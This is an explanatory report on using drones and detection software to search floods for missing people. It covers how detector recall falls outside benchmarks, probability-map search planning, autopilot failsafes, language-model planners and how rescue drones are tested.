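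Real photographs give the low-light result some support. One of the detectors found 2 of the 759 people in 300 drone photographs taken at dusk or at night. Those photographs showed city scenes, so the change of setting may explain part of the failure.

When the detectors failed, they usually marked nothing instead of marking the wrong place. Pilots would find this error hard to notice, because an image with no marks could mean either that the river is empty or that the software has missed everyone in it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend measuring the light during the flight and not using the detector as the main search method in conditions where its recall is close to zero.

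### The search for Patricia Wu-Murad

A search in 2023 had already shown that a good benchmark score guarantees little in the field. Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, disappeared on a mountain trail in southern Nara, Japan, on 10 April. The authorities stopped looking after three days, and her family brought in private teams, whose drones collected 128 photographs and 243 videos. Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, took two frames from each second of video, for 18,759 pictures in all, and ran two kinds of detection software on them.

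Manzini and Murphy trained one detector on HERIDAL. On its test photographs, the detector reached 78.6% precision and 84.0% recall, comparable with the best detectors of the time. In the pictures from Japan, it marked something in 1,377 frames. People checked them all and passed four to the search teams, but none produced a useful lead. The other program used the RX colour method. Manzini and Murphy discarded pictures with only small patches of odd colour or with more than four patches, but people still had to check the remaining 5,234, and they found none worth passing on.

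The software's failure to find Wu-Murad is weak evidence against it, because she may not have been in any of the pictures. The terrain was steep and densely wooded, and the drones appear to have covered only part of it. Members of the search team are a better test because they were plainly visible in some frames. The trained detector routinely missed them and marked bushes, rocks and branches as people. Manzini and Murphy did not count how many searchers it missed, so there is no field recall to compare with the 84.0%.

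They blame much of this on the training pictures. People in the standard collections often wear clean, bright clothes and stand in the open or on a trail, and some are holding a drone controller. Missing people are often dirty and tend to seek shelter. The pictures from Japan were also taken from a mix of heights and camera angles, whereas HERIDAL's were taken from directly overhead, at between 40 and 65 m. Flying the drone differently could remove some of this mismatch, but not the differences in how people look.

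Murphy and Manzini knew of only three real searches that had used such software by 2023. The only successful one was in Poland in 2021, where the missing person was on foot, in a normal posture and in an open area. The other two, the search for Wu-Murad and the search after the Blanco River flood, did not succeed.

### How well do detectors work in places they have not seen?

The Wu-Murad case suggested that published recall figures were too high for unfamiliar places, but it did not show by how much. Venkat and Anjali's study of November 2026 comes closer to measuring the difference because it tested the software on places that had not been used to train or tune it.

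Drone pictures taken seconds apart are almost identical, so if a researcher divides them randomly into training and test sets, the detector trains on near-copies of the test pictures. In one public copy of the HERIDAL dataset, Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test photographs were exact duplicates of training photographs. They removed the duplicates and grouped the remaining 1,582 photographs, with 3,091 people, by location. They then trained a standard small detector, YOLO11n, on some locations, set its threshold on another, and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups until each of the 15 locations had been used for testing.

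In a side experiment on thermal pictures, the researchers compared the published division of the data with one in which no recording session appeared in both the training and test sets. Their own very small detector found 32.7% of people under the published division and 12.3% under the stricter one. They inferred the sessions from file numbers and called the comparison exploratory, but a gap that large is a reason to be cautious about scores from randomly divided pictures.

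A search drone has a small computer and a weak radio link, so Venkat and Anjali proposed that it send only the 16 highest-scoring cut-outs from each photograph to the ground, where a second network would score them again. They included this second check in the main test on the stored HERIDAL photographs, with thresholds meant to allow 0.5 false alarms per photograph.

| Set-up | Recall, with 95% interval | False alarms per photograph |
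|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 45.1% (38.0–61.0%) | 0.87 |
| Detector alone, 16 best marks only | 44.9% (37.7–61.0%) | 0.86 |
| Same 16 marks, scored again on the ground | 53.7% (46.2–66.3%) | 0.64 |

The detector found roughly half of the people, in daylight and on dry mountainsides. With the ground model, a looser threshold aimed at one false alarm per photograph raised the share of people found to 61.6%, with 1.15 false alarms per photograph. Both shares are well below the 84% or more that detectors had reached on HERIDAL's own test photographs, although the studies used different detectors and different rules for what counted as a hit.

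The ground model raised recall by 8.8 points, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 12.5. That gain seems real, though Venkat and Anjali chose this analysis after seeing the results, and about half of the gain came from one location with 1,312 of the people. The drop in false alarms is less certain, because they fell at only six of the 15 locations and the interval for the change included zero.

The most awkward result for a rescue team may be that YOLO11n alone produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms at new places as its threshold was supposed to allow. In the worst case, a setting meant to give one false alarm per photograph gave about three. Presumably the rocks and bushes at the new places looked more like people than those at the place where the researchers had set the threshold. A flood team has the same problem, since it can't know beforehand how much debris that looks like people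 the water has left behind.

Venkat and Anjali also tested both detectors on new video from a site that neither had trained on. The walker who was found so often in the tiling test wore red on pale gravel. They then filmed a person keeping still in ordinary earth-coloured clothes, lying in the open at 117 m, sitting by a tree at 90 m and half under branches at 60 m. With either detector, this person was among the 16 best marks in 0% to 7.5% of frames. The test was generous, because a mark didn't have to pass any threshold to count.

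Detection was much better at the lower heights when the same person wore a bright vest. YOLO11n's 16 best marks included the person in up to 100% of frames at 90 m and 95% at 60 m, though both detectors remained poor at 117 m. The clips show one person at one site, and the pose, height and cover changed together, so they don't show which of these mattered most. Still, a motionless person the colour of soil is close to what a team is looking for on a muddy riverbank, and the team shouldn't be reassured by any of the recall figures from mountain photographs.

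### Looking through the trees

Airborne optical sectioning, a thermal method developed in Austria, did far better at finding people hidden from view. It combines many pictures taken along the drone's path. Software lines up the ground in all the pictures and then averages them. A branch high above the ground blurs because it appears in a different place in each picture, while the heat of a person lying still on the ground stays visible because it appears in the same place. A trained detector then searches the combined image.

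*Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning* (2020) reported 96% precision and 93% recall with this approach. *An autonomous drone for search and rescue in forests* (Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, 2021) described a more demanding test, which ran the whole process on board a drone in 17 field experiments across several types of forest. The drone found 38 of 42 hidden people: 30 of 34 on fixed flight paths, and all 8 when it could change course to re-check possible finds.

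If the 42 people count as independent trials, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 78% to 96%. The eight successes out of eight are too few to establish a rate near 100%, since the same method gives a lower limit of about 68%. The lower limit for all 42 people is still far above the 45% to 54% that YOLO11n reached on people who were mostly in the open.

The comparison isn't fair because the forest drone worked under much narrower conditions. Venkat and Anjali report that it flew at about 35 m and 1 metre per second, and covered roughly 6 hectares over eight flights. The colour camera described above could cover the same area in four photographs from 100 m. The people in the forest also had to be warmer than their surroundings and keep still while the drone took its pictures, and the software needed an accurate camera position for each picture.

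In a flood, the method might suit a wooded bank or island where someone is likely to have taken shelter. It would be a poor choice for finding a person drifting in the current, who would blur like the branches, and it could not find a body that had cooled to the temperature of the mud. Sending only the drone's detections to the rescue team would be useful almost anywhere, because the drone could then work over a slow, intermittent satellite link after a flood had knocked out the phone network. Venkat and Anjali suggest using a fast colour search to pick out areas for a slow thermal drone to examine, but they have not yet tested this.

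### Do any training pictures show real flood victims?

In *Why drones and AI can't quickly find missing flood victims, yet* (The Conversation, July 2025; republished by NDTV), Murphy and Manzini gave three reasons why flood victims are harder to find than lost hikers. Victims look different because water, mud or debris hides part of the body. Developers had no suitable collections of aerial pictures showing people in that state to train on. Searchers also often tilt the camera, which makes the position of a mark uncertain. Better flying practice can deal with the tilt, but the other two problems need new pictures.

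Several collections of flood images were already in use or have appeared since then. Tran, Van and colleagues (2025) reported the best scores, 98.4% precision and 100% recall, in *Development of a Drone-Based Rescue Platform with Intelligent Human Detection*. They trained their detector on roughly 700 aerial photographs, many of them of flood and storm victims. Their examples include people on rooftops and people partly under water, which is closer to a flood search than anything in HERIDAL.

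The score is hard to rely on. Tran and colleagues split the photographs at random, with a quarter for validation, and did not say whether pictures of the same scene could end up in both the training and validation sets. Venkat and Anjali tried to avoid this problem. The validation set was also small, at about 175 pictures, and there was no field trial. The detector may be good at finding visible people in floods, but Tran and colleagues did not report how well it finds someone buried in driftwood.

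Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, used 435 drone pictures of flooding in Germany's Ahr valley to train a detector to find cars and people. Its average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1, was 0.255 for the two classes together and 0.425 for cars. If the joint figure is a plain average of the two, as is usual, the figure for people was only about 0.085. The researchers wanted to explain the software's decisions, not to build the best possible detector, and they concentrated on cars because the results for cars were better. More training pictures would probably help, but the result is a reason to be cautious about a claim of 100% recall.

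Other flood collections are smaller or have a different purpose. *AVERY* (2025) describes a collection of about 100 pictures in which stranded people and vehicles are labelled. It is for software that accepts written requests, such as a request to mark anyone who may need rescue. FloodNet has 2,343 drone photographs taken after Hurricane Harvey in the United States, but none of its ten labels is for people. *Leveraging Self-Supervised Features for Efficient Flooded Region Identification in UAV Aerial Images* (2025) lists the labels, which include buildings, roads, water, trees and vehicles.

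Image collections from the sea at least show people in water. SeaDronesSee contains swimmers photographed from 9 m up to 140 m and probably beyond 200 m, according to *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025). *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (2026) uses MOBDrone, a set of rescue videos with labels for people, boats, surfboards, wood and lifebuoys. A typical person in it measures about 23 by 26 pixels. The study correctly kept all clips from the same original video together, in either the training set or the test set. Both collections could help a detector find a head above the water in a wide, open flood, but they are less relevant to a brown river full of branches.

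The most progress on this complaint has been with unusual postures. In July 2026, Büttner and colleagues published 9,788 thermal pictures, with volunteers lying and sitting as injured people might, and a separate test set of 1,988 pictures from rescue operations and exercises. They took the training pictures with a handheld camera from cable cars, bridges and towers, because the camera could not be triggered remotely from a drone. But the setting is the Alps, and the volunteers were not covered in mud. *WiSARD* (2023), which pairs colour and thermal pictures from drone flights, is also a wilderness collection.

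None of these collections fully addresses the complaint. The flood pictures mostly show people who are visible and alive, on a roof or in open water. Rescuers need to reach this group more urgently, and a detector trained on these pictures could still save lives. The collections still include no sizeable public set of pictures of people tangled in debris and covered in mud, so there is no recall figure for them. Such pictures would be hard to obtain because photographing real victims raises problems of consent, but researchers could place volunteers or dummies in mud and driftwood and photograph them from the air.

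### How many marks would someone have to check?

Venkat and Anjali measured 0.64 false alarms per photograph with the ground model. At that rate, the 8,000 photographs from ten flights would produce about 5,100 false alarms to check. This is only an illustration, because the rate comes from mountain photographs. In a flood, it could be higher where there is strong glare or a bank covered in rubbish, and might be lower over plain brown water.

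Checking the software's marks at ten seconds each would take about 14 hours, compared with 22 hours for looking through every photograph at the same pace. The software would save only about a third of the time, and at that setting it missed 46% of the people. But a small cut-out from a photograph should take less time to check than the whole photograph. At two seconds per cut-out, checking would take under three hours in total, and a few people sharing the work could finish soon after the last flight.

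The detector may mark the same log in several overlapping photographs, so software that combined marks at the same position could shorten the list considerably. Overlap also gives the detector more than one chance to find a missing person. If it had an independent 46% chance of missing someone in each of two photographs, it would miss that person in both 21% of the time. But mud or branches that hide a person in one photograph will often hide them in the next, so the true chance of missing them in both is probably between 21% and 46%.

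A team can always shorten the list of marked pictures by raising the threshold. The detector in the Wu-Murad search marked about 7% of its pictures, which would be around 590 out of 8,000. That number is manageable, but the detector missed searchers in plain view.

Murphy and Manzini suggest having the software look for an easier target, the debris where the current tends to leave bodies. It could mark heaps large enough to hide a person, or artificial colours, straight lines and right angles among the driftwood. This would also produce many marks, but searchers would want to check a correctly marked heap even if nobody was in it.

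## How does a drone search a flooded area without a pilot steering it?

A drone searching without a pilot at the controls works out its position and corrects its course many times a second, and every few minutes it needs a new place to look. Most of the positioning and course correction relies on conventional control engineering. To cover the search area, crews usually fly parallel lines, while researchers are trying out probability maps and, more recently, language models to choose where to look next.

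### Keeping the drone in the air

The drone estimates its position by combining satellite fixes with readings from motion sensors, a barometer and sometimes a camera. Satellite fixes can jump, so the autopilot, the software that keeps the drone level and on course, checks each one. According to *GPS Failsafe and Glitch Protection*, part of the manual for the free autopilot ArduPilot, the software predicts the new position from the last position and velocity and, by default, accepts a fix within 5 metres of that prediction.

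Where satellite signals don't reach, software can estimate a drone's movement from how the camera picture shifts between frames. Schleich, Quenzel and Behnke (2025), in *Remote Autonomy for Multiple Small Low-cost UAVs in GNSS-denied Search and Rescue*, used this method to fly ordinary DJI drones indoors. By the software's own estimate, the test drone settled about 5 cm from each target. The method has a weakness over floods because the water in the picture also moves.

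The autopilot compares the drone's position with the next waypoint, a point on the planned route, and uses the difference to set speed and direction. The drones that Schleich and colleagues flew then adjust this course to avoid obstacles, using distance readings taken in a horizontal ring. Their software treats each obstacle as a push that gets stronger at close range, and picks the direction closest to the original one that is free of any push. If no direction keeps the preferred distance from obstacles, the software accepts a smaller distance, and if there is still no way through, the drone stops. The readings can miss a branch or cable just above or below the ring, and one of the drones, the Mini 3 Pro, measures distance only ahead and behind.

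The battery limits how far the drone can go. Suppose a drone can fly for 25 minutes and turns back when 25% of its charge is left. It then has about six minutes of flight, enough for 3.75 km at 10 metres per second, so it would come down short of its base if it were 5 km away. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual page for another free autopilot, recommends a setting that compares the flight time left with the time needed to get back and land. This rule needs the battery's capacity, which is blank by default on some set-ups. If nobody enters the capacity, the rule never triggers and gives no warning, although the simpler percentage rule still applies.

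When the link to the pilot breaks, PX4 normally makes the drone hover for a set delay. If the link does not recover, the drone takes the action the crew chose before take-off, such as returning or landing. If two faults trigger different actions, the drone takes the more severe one. For example, if one fault triggers a return and another a landing, the drone lands.

Losing satellite positioning is harder to deal with because the drone needs a position to fly home. In an autonomous mode, PX4 first tries to return. If it has only a local position estimate, it lands where it is, and if it has no estimate, it descends. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the drone lands by default, and the pilot can still steer it sideways on the way down. ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe* describes an alternative in which the drone flies home, or part of the way, without a reliable fix. The choice matters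 more in a flood because a drone that lands may come down in the water.

None of these failure rules is learned. In the system from Schleich and colleagues, the position estimate, steering and obstacle avoidance are also conventional. The system uses learned networks to recognise people, so that the camera can follow them, and to match features between pictures, so that it can build a 3D map. Even the most ambitious recent systems, described below, use a learned model to pick waypoints and a conventional controller to fly to them. A bad output from the model is therefore unlikely to flip the drone over, but it can send the drone to the wrong place.

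### From parallel lines to a probability map

A drone flying in parallel lines takes longer to cover an area when its photographs overlap more. At a height of 100 m, the colour camera described earlier photographs a strip 150 m wide. With the 60% overlap that Murphy and Manzini advise, the lines are 60 m apart, so a square kilometre takes 17 passes. At 10 metres per second, these take about 28 minutes, not counting turns, which is longer than a cheap drone's battery lasts. With only 20% overlap, the drone needs 9 passes and 15 minutes, but most of the ground appears in fewer photographs.

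Flying in parallel lines is a good plan when nobody knows where the missing person might be. Usually, rescuers have a clue, such as a last sighting, a phone call or a car in a ditch. A probability map divides the area into cells and uses these clues to give each cell a probability that the person is there. The drone can then start with the cells that have the highest probability.

Each unsuccessful search changes the map. Let p be the probability that the person is in a cell, and d the chance that a search of that cell would find a person who is there. The drone can come back with nothing for two reasons. Either the person is elsewhere, which has probability 1 − p, or the person is there and the search missed them, which has probability p(1 − d). Together these add up to 1 − pd. The new probability for the searched cell is the second reason's share of the total:

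p′ = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Every other cell, with a probability q, rises to q / (1 − pd).

Suppose a flooded area has three cells, and the missing person has a 0.4 probability of being in a farmyard, 0.3 of being on a wooded bank and 0.3 of being on a road. The drone searches the farmyard with a 0.7 chance of detecting the person if they are there (d = 0.7), and finds nobody. The probability of that result was 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. The probability for the farmyard therefore falls to 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) / 0.72 = 0.17, while the probabilities for the bank and the road each rise to 0.3 / 0.72 = 0.42. The drone should search one of those two next.

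A planner also has to allow for travel time, search time and battery. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling*, let a drone take a cell only if it has enough energy to fly there, search it and return with a reserve. By their figures, a two-minute search over dense forest 5 km from base needs about 181 kJ of a full 500 kJ charge. One planner they tested used a probability map to rank the remaining cells by expected detections per second of travel and searching.

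### When the drone has already missed someone

d has to account for every step of the search, from the camera to the person who checks the marks. It is easy to set d too high, for example by using a detector's score on clean benchmark photographs.

Suppose the person in the farmyard is covered in mud, and the true d is 0.2 instead of 0.7. After one failed search, the farmyard's probability should fall only to 0.35, and that of each of the other two cells should rise to 0.33. If all three cells are equally quick and equally hard to search, the best plan is to search the farmyard again. Software that uses 0.7 lowers the farmyard's probability to 0.17 and sends the drone to another cell, even though the person is in the farmyard.

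The error gets worse as the assumed d approaches 1. At 0.95, the farmyard's original 0.4 shrinks to 0.02 before every cell is rescaled by the same factor. In a larger area, the drone would search every other cell that began above 0.02 before returning to the farmyard, and by then the battery might be flat or the person might have been swept away. With d set to 1, a single failed search reduces the cell to zero, and no later failure elsewhere can raise it again.

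Setting d too low makes the drone waste time on cells it has already searched properly, but usually only a few minutes, so it seems sensible to err on the low side. The rule also treats each pass as an independent chance of finding the person, although whatever hid them once will often do so again. A second search is therefore more useful if it changes the camera angle or the type of camera.

Simulations tend to overestimate how reliably drones detect people. In *Terrain-Informed UAV Path Planning for Mountain Search*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assumed that a drone always finds a person inside its camera's view, so that they could compare routes without modelling the camera. They limited that view to 900 square metres, much less than the camera would cover. Their planner, which used the slope of the ground to predict where a lost walker might go, succeeded in 88.9% of simulated searches.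 Zhang and colleagues varied the probability of detection by terrain, from 0.55 in dense forest to 0.95 on meadows, trails, creeks and ponds. A probability of 0.95 may suit a hiker standing beside a pond, but it would be dangerous to assume the same for someone in a muddy river.

### Victims who drift

A map also goes out of date when the person moves. Someone floating at 1 metre per second crosses a 250-metre-wide cell in about four minutes, so after a ten-minute search they may be more than two cells downstream. The software has to shift the probabilities between searches as well as update them after each one.

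For example, suppose the three cells lie along a river, with the farmyard upstream, then the bank, then the road. After the failed search, their probabilities are 0.17, 0.42 and 0.42. If half of the probability in each cell then drifts one cell downstream, the farmyard has 0.08, the bank 0.29 and the road 0.42. The remaining 0.21 is the chance that the person has drifted off the map, so the search area must grow. Drift can also carry someone into a cell that the drone has already searched, so a crew can't permanently rule that cell out.

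It is hard to decide how far to shift the map because a person may float with the current, catch on a tree or climb out and walk away, and each possibility needs its own share of the probability. Wang and colleagues modelled three kinds of movement, all for people on foot at no more than 2 metres per second. They cite work by Javier Muñoz that used the positions of particles in the sea to predict where a target might be, which is closer to what a flood search needs. River rescuers could presumably adapt his method, though a flood also carries people through buildings and fences.

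### Several drones at once

More drones can cover more cells before a person drifts away, provided they do not all go to the same place. Song, Bai and colleagues (2025) simulated teams of 16, 20 and 24 drones that had no map of the water, in *Multi-UAV Flood Monitoring via CVT with Gaussian Mixture of Density Functions*. Each drone takes the ground that is nearer to it than to any other drone. When a camera detects water, the software adds a peak to a shared map at that spot. Each drone then moves towards the centre of its own patch, weighted towards the peaks. The team therefore gathers over the flood but stays spread out.

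The method finds water, not people, but in principle the shared map could hold the probability of finding someone instead. The drones would still need to be able to share the map. If two drones lose contact, both may search the same road, and neither drone's map will show that the other found no one there.

Haddad, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Drone Swarms to Search for Victims in Post-Disaster Areas*, avoided this difficulty by assuming that communication always works. In their simulation, each drone picks its next site from a heat map and can join others in a V formation to save energy. The assumption makes planning manageable, but it is badly wrong for a flood that has knocked out the phone masts.

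*Smart Search System of Autonomous Flight UAVs for Disaster Rescue* (Oh and Han, 2021) describes a system designed to keep working when communications fail, and reports real test flights. Fixed-wing drones flew over two sites, one about 4 km by 4 km and the other about 1 km by 1 km, and homed in on a radio signal from a mock survivor. They estimated distance roughly from the signal's strength, since in open space a signal 20 decibels weaker comes from ten times as far away. Strength alone is unreliable at long range, so they also timed the signal's journey. The drones shared their readings while they could, and one that lost contact could continue on its own readings, though less accurately. The method requires the survivor to carry a working transmitter, and many people in a flood will have lost or soaked their phones.

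In *GLIDE*, Farrell, Li and Christensen (2025) describe a simpler way to handle a broken link. The drone stores its detections, each under one kilobyte, and sends them when the connection returns, so a rescue team would receive them late instead of losing them.

### Language models as planners

A large language model is software trained on vast amounts of text that responds to written requests. It could help plan searches because many clues arrive as sentences, such as a caller's report that a father is with a seven-year-old and can hear running water. Conventional planning software needs someone to turn this report into numbers, but a language model can work from the sentence itself and infer, for instance, that the child limits how far the two can walk.

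Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation where ten drones searched for five missing hikers in a 7 km square divided into 784 cells. In each round, a language model ranked the cells from the clues, the terrain and the results so far. An ordinary optimisation program then assigned the drones. With the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the system found all five people in all five runs, on average about 18 minutes after takeoff. None of the six conventional planners found everyone. Parallel sweeps found nobody, and a probability map that started from the same clues found three people in every run.

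The comparison with the clue-based map is impressive because that planner also updated its probabilities and allowed for movement. But the five runs used the same map, clues and destinations, so they were closer to one search repeated five times than to five different searches. The energy limit was also so tight that the sweeps ended after 14 rounds, having covered at most 140 of the 784 cells. The language model was also given background notes with walking speeds that matched the simulated hikers and a hint that lost people look for water, which is where one of the families went.

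The language model also made mistakes. In 26% of its replies, it prioritised cells that nobody could enter, such as impassable ground, but the optimiser discarded these before any drone moved. When Zhang and colleagues let the language model assign the drones directly, invalid replies rose to 52% and the drones found everyone in only two of the five runs. A smaller model, Qwen Flash, gave invalid replies 93% of the time and never completed the search. Some of the stronger models were slow. Qwen Plus took about four minutes a round, long enough for the current to carry a person out of a cell.

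It might be reasonable to use a language model to turn clues into starting probabilities and the formula above to update them. The formula is exact and takes almost no computing time, whereas the model works from an instruction that an empty search lowers a cell's priority but doesn't prove the cell empty. The clue-based map's poor result is some evidence against this approach, but its starting probabilities did not come from a language model, so nobody has properly tested the combination.

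Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, so in principle they could steer a drone using pictures from its camera. *FlySearch* (2025) tests this in simulation. A model receives camera pictures overlaid with a grid of coordinates and has to direct the drone to an object described in words. Slow responses are a problem in real flight, because the drone uses up its battery if it hovers while waiting for each answer. *AirHunt* (2026) addresses this with a faster motion planner that keeps the drone moving while the model estimates, from selected pictures, how likely the target is to be in each region.

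*OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a model small enough to run on the drone. The model uses pictures and a written instruction to produce the next 12 waypoints, ten times a second. In 300 real flights at ten places, including campuses, factories and parks, it reached its goal 53% of the time, although its training included no real flights. Its success rate in unfamiliar simulated places was 51%, which suggests that it performs about as well in reality as in simulation. It is still far too unreliable to guide a drone to stranded people without supervision.

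*Towards Reliable Aerial–Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (Mondal, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious use of learned software. A vision-language model labelled the drone's pictures but did not steer it. A learned planner chooses the order of visits and the points where the drone meets a ground robot, which carries and recharges it. In computed test problems of the sizes used in training, the planner's missions were about 11% to 12% shorter than a conventional method's when the planner could choose the best of 1,024 candidate routes.

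The table sets out how much of each system flew and how much people still had to provide.

| System | Flown for real | Simulated | Supplied by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 300 flights at ten places | All the flight training, and 1,100 further test flights | The written instruction for each flight |
| Mondal and colleagues | One drone and one ground robot on a grass field 50 m square, with mannequins and smoke | Recharging, and tests of the software that shortens a route when the battery runs low | The area to search, and the final landing by hand |
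| Farrell and colleagues | Two drones and a driverless golf cart | Separate tests of the cart's route planning | The search drone's route |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | The whole search | The clues, the terrain map and notes on how lost people behave |

None of these tests took place over a flood. The only system that picked its search cells from clues was tested only in simulation, while the search drone in *GLIDE* followed a route supplied from outside the system. The mannequin search came closest to a complete rescue exercise, but it covered a quarter of a hectare of flat grass from a height of 7 m. The drone visited every cell in turn, which was essentially a parallel sweep with a plan for managing the battery.

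The battery plan needed software that could change it. In simulation, Mondal and colleagues slowed the drone by 15% and added gusts and position errors. Of the flights that were already close to the battery limit, 83% went over it without replanning, compared with 20% when the software could drop some visits or move the meeting point. Because some flights still went over the limit, a flood team would want a larger battery reserve than these flights had.

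### One person, several drones

Schleich and colleagues built a control station that lets one operator set up and supervise several drones, and they flew three at once in an industrial hall. The operator sees all the video feeds and a shared 3D map, and can set waypoints for one drone while the others carry on. The test shows that supervising three drones is technically possible, but it didn't measure how many a tired person could manage at a real disaster. The researchers had yet to run their planned study with first responders.

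The system also involves more people than the number of drones suggests. Each drone has its own remote controller, with an app designed for a safety pilot who can take over. If every drone needs a safety pilot, the system makes coordination easier but doesn't reduce the number of staff.

How many drones one operator can handle depends on how closely each needs watching. At level 3 of the automation scale, the operator has to supervise constantly, so even two drones would divide their attention. At level 4, the operator only has to answer alerts. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, one person could in theory handle ten. But several alerts often come at once, for example when a gust hits all the drones, so a safe number would be well below ten.

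Checking images could fill the operator's time long before flying does. At the false-alarm rate measured on mountain pictures, the detector would raise about 26 false alarms a minute on one drone's images, and checking each for two seconds would take 51 seconds of every minute. A service that wants one person to oversee several drones therefore needs other people to check the alarms, or a detector that raises far fewer false ones.

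Designers differ on which actions need human approval. Schleich and colleagues require explicit clearance from the safety pilot before a drone flies itself, and the operator has to start the manoeuvre through a doorway. In *GLIDE*, the golf cart sets off without further approval once the drones have identified a victim. That may be acceptable on a test course, but in a flood the first detection could be a log, and the vehicle sent to it might be needed elsewhere. It would make sense to require approval before a drone descends close to people, drops a load or leaves its assigned area, but not before it steers around a tree.

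Systems also differ in how the pilot can override the software. With the DJI-based system, the pilot can cancel autonomous flight by moving the control sticks. On PX4, this doesn't work while the drone hovers after a fault, and the pilot normally has to switch flight mode. A pilot trained on one system could lose several seconds on the other. PX4 also rejects a destination outside the flight boundary. Once the battery rule has sent a drone home, PX4 doesn't cancel the return just because the estimate improves.

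Even a pilot with full control of a drone acts after a delay. Schleich and colleagues measured 0.84 seconds between a command from the control station and the moment the operator could see the result. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers more than 8 metres in that time. They therefore had the operator move a virtual target on the 3D map. The target responds at once, and the drone follows it. Software running next to the drone's own radio link handles quick reactions, such as stopping before a wall.

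The operator may receive information that conflicts with the map, such as a villager's report that a family is in the school when the map gives the school a probability of 2%. The operator should be able to send a drone there immediately, but should also enter the report as a clue so that the other drones' plans take it into account. If the drone finds nobody, the system should update the school's probability by the same rule as any other cell's, using a realistic value of d for people inside a building.

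## How are rescue drones tested?

Developers and rescue services test drones in simulation, on stored pictures, on standard flying courses, in exercises with dummies or volunteers, and in real rescues. The later methods in this list are more realistic but give testers less control. In a simulation, researchers know where every victim is and can repeat the same flood many times. After a real flood, they may never learn how many people the drone failed to detect.

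### Simulations and stored pictures

A simulation can cover far more missions than anyone could fly. Mondal and colleagues trained their route planner on 5.12 million computer-generated missions for each of three mission sizes. The smallest missions lasted about 40 minutes, so one drone would need nearly 400 years to fly that many. The largest training missions had 45 places to visit. When the researchers gave the planner 60 or 75 places, its missions were still 10% to 13% shorter than a conventional method's.

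The planner can therefore handle more places than it was trained on, but the researchers could test this only because they varied the number. A simulation can't reveal a hazard that nobody wrote into it, such as a cable across the river or spray on the lens. Simulation is more useful for ruling out designs, since a planner that drains the battery in a simulated light wind isn't worth flying over a real flood. A team can also check the simulator by flying a few of the same missions with a real drone. If the simulator underestimates battery use by a fifth in calm air, its predictions for gusty weather are unlikely to be reliable.

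An image benchmark is a fixed set of pictures with every person labelled. It tests only the detector, but it lets researchers compare detectors on the same pictures. Scores depend heavily on whether the detector was trained on pictures of the same places. In the held-out test on mountain photographs, the detector found only about half of the people.

Even a sound benchmark score measures only one step of a search. Suppose the drone's route covers 90% of the people in an area, the detector marks half of those, and the person checking the marks accepts 80% of the correct ones. The rescue team then learns of 36% of the people (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8). A benchmark could provide only the detector's 50%, since the other two figures depend on the flight and the crew.

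### A flying course made of buckets

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has designed more than 30 tests of how well a crew can fly a small drone and point its camera. NIST's *Open Test Lane Forms Book* (2022) contains the forms for the five basic tests, which take place in an open lane. NIST (2021) lists the tasks as position (holding the drone still), traverse (flying it along the lane), orbit (circling a stand), inspect (examining targets closely) and recon (scouting a route). Two harder lanes, one with obstacles and one in a confined space, add perching and flying near walls, posts and the ground.

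The targets sit inside buckets that point in several directions from a stand. The camera can capture a whole target only when it is in line with the mouth of the bucket, so a picture of the whole target proves that the drone was in the right place. One version of each test measures manoeuvring, and another measures what the crew can make out with the camera.

According to NIST, the distance between stands equals the flying height, so the test lane scales with the aircraft. One layout has stands 3 metres apart. The clock starts at launch and stops after the last task, and the usual limit is five minutes per test, or 25 minutes for all five. Under NIST's rules, a trial ends if the drone touches any object or strays far from the intended path. In one layout, 20 targets are worth five points each, for a total of 100.

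NIST lets each organisation set its own pass mark, since a crew working among power lines needs more precision than one working over open fields. A standards committee at ASTM International is adopting the tests, and the US fire-protection standard for public safety drones already refers to them as job requirements. NIST says the tests mainly suit aircraft that take off and land vertically. The equipment is cheap, and Fire Engineering's *Evaluating sUAS Drone Pilot Skills* notes that crews can build it from materials sold at any large hardware store. A volunteer team in Nepal and a fire department in Texas could fly much the same course and compare scores.

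Each score belongs to a pilot and an aircraft together. A crew that scores 70 may have a clumsy pilot or a drone with a delayed video picture, and the remedy is training in one case and a new drone in the other. To tell these apart, an agency can have two pilots fly the same two drones:

| | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot 1 | 90 | 70 |
| Pilot 2 | 80 | 60 |

In this invented example, changing the drone lowers the score by 20 points and changing the pilot lowers it by 10, so the agency should look at the drone first. Real scores vary from run to run and improve with practice, so the agency would need several runs of each pairing, in mixed order. The combined score may be enough to decide whether a crew is ready to deploy, because the pilot and the drone will go to the flood together.

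If software flies the drone through the test lane, the score measures how precisely it can position the camera. But the buckets are in known places, so a programmer could write software that passes the test and is useless elsewhere. The test also involves no searching, so even a perfect score is no evidence that a detector can find a person's head in muddy floodwater.

NIST also places its targets in larger scenarios, including wide-area searches and inspections of vehicles and buildings. A flood agency could fix buckets to anchored rafts, half-sunken cars and rooftops. The same scoring would measure how well a crew can hold the camera steady over moving water.

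### Radio links in Manhattan

A flying course lacks the radio noise, tall buildings and unfamiliar streets of a real city. The National Urban Security Technology Laboratory, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, tests drones in these conditions by having experienced emergency pilots fly and rate them. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the MSSC* compares the laboratory's reports to those in the magazine *Consumer Reports* because both describe products in plain language and include user feedback.

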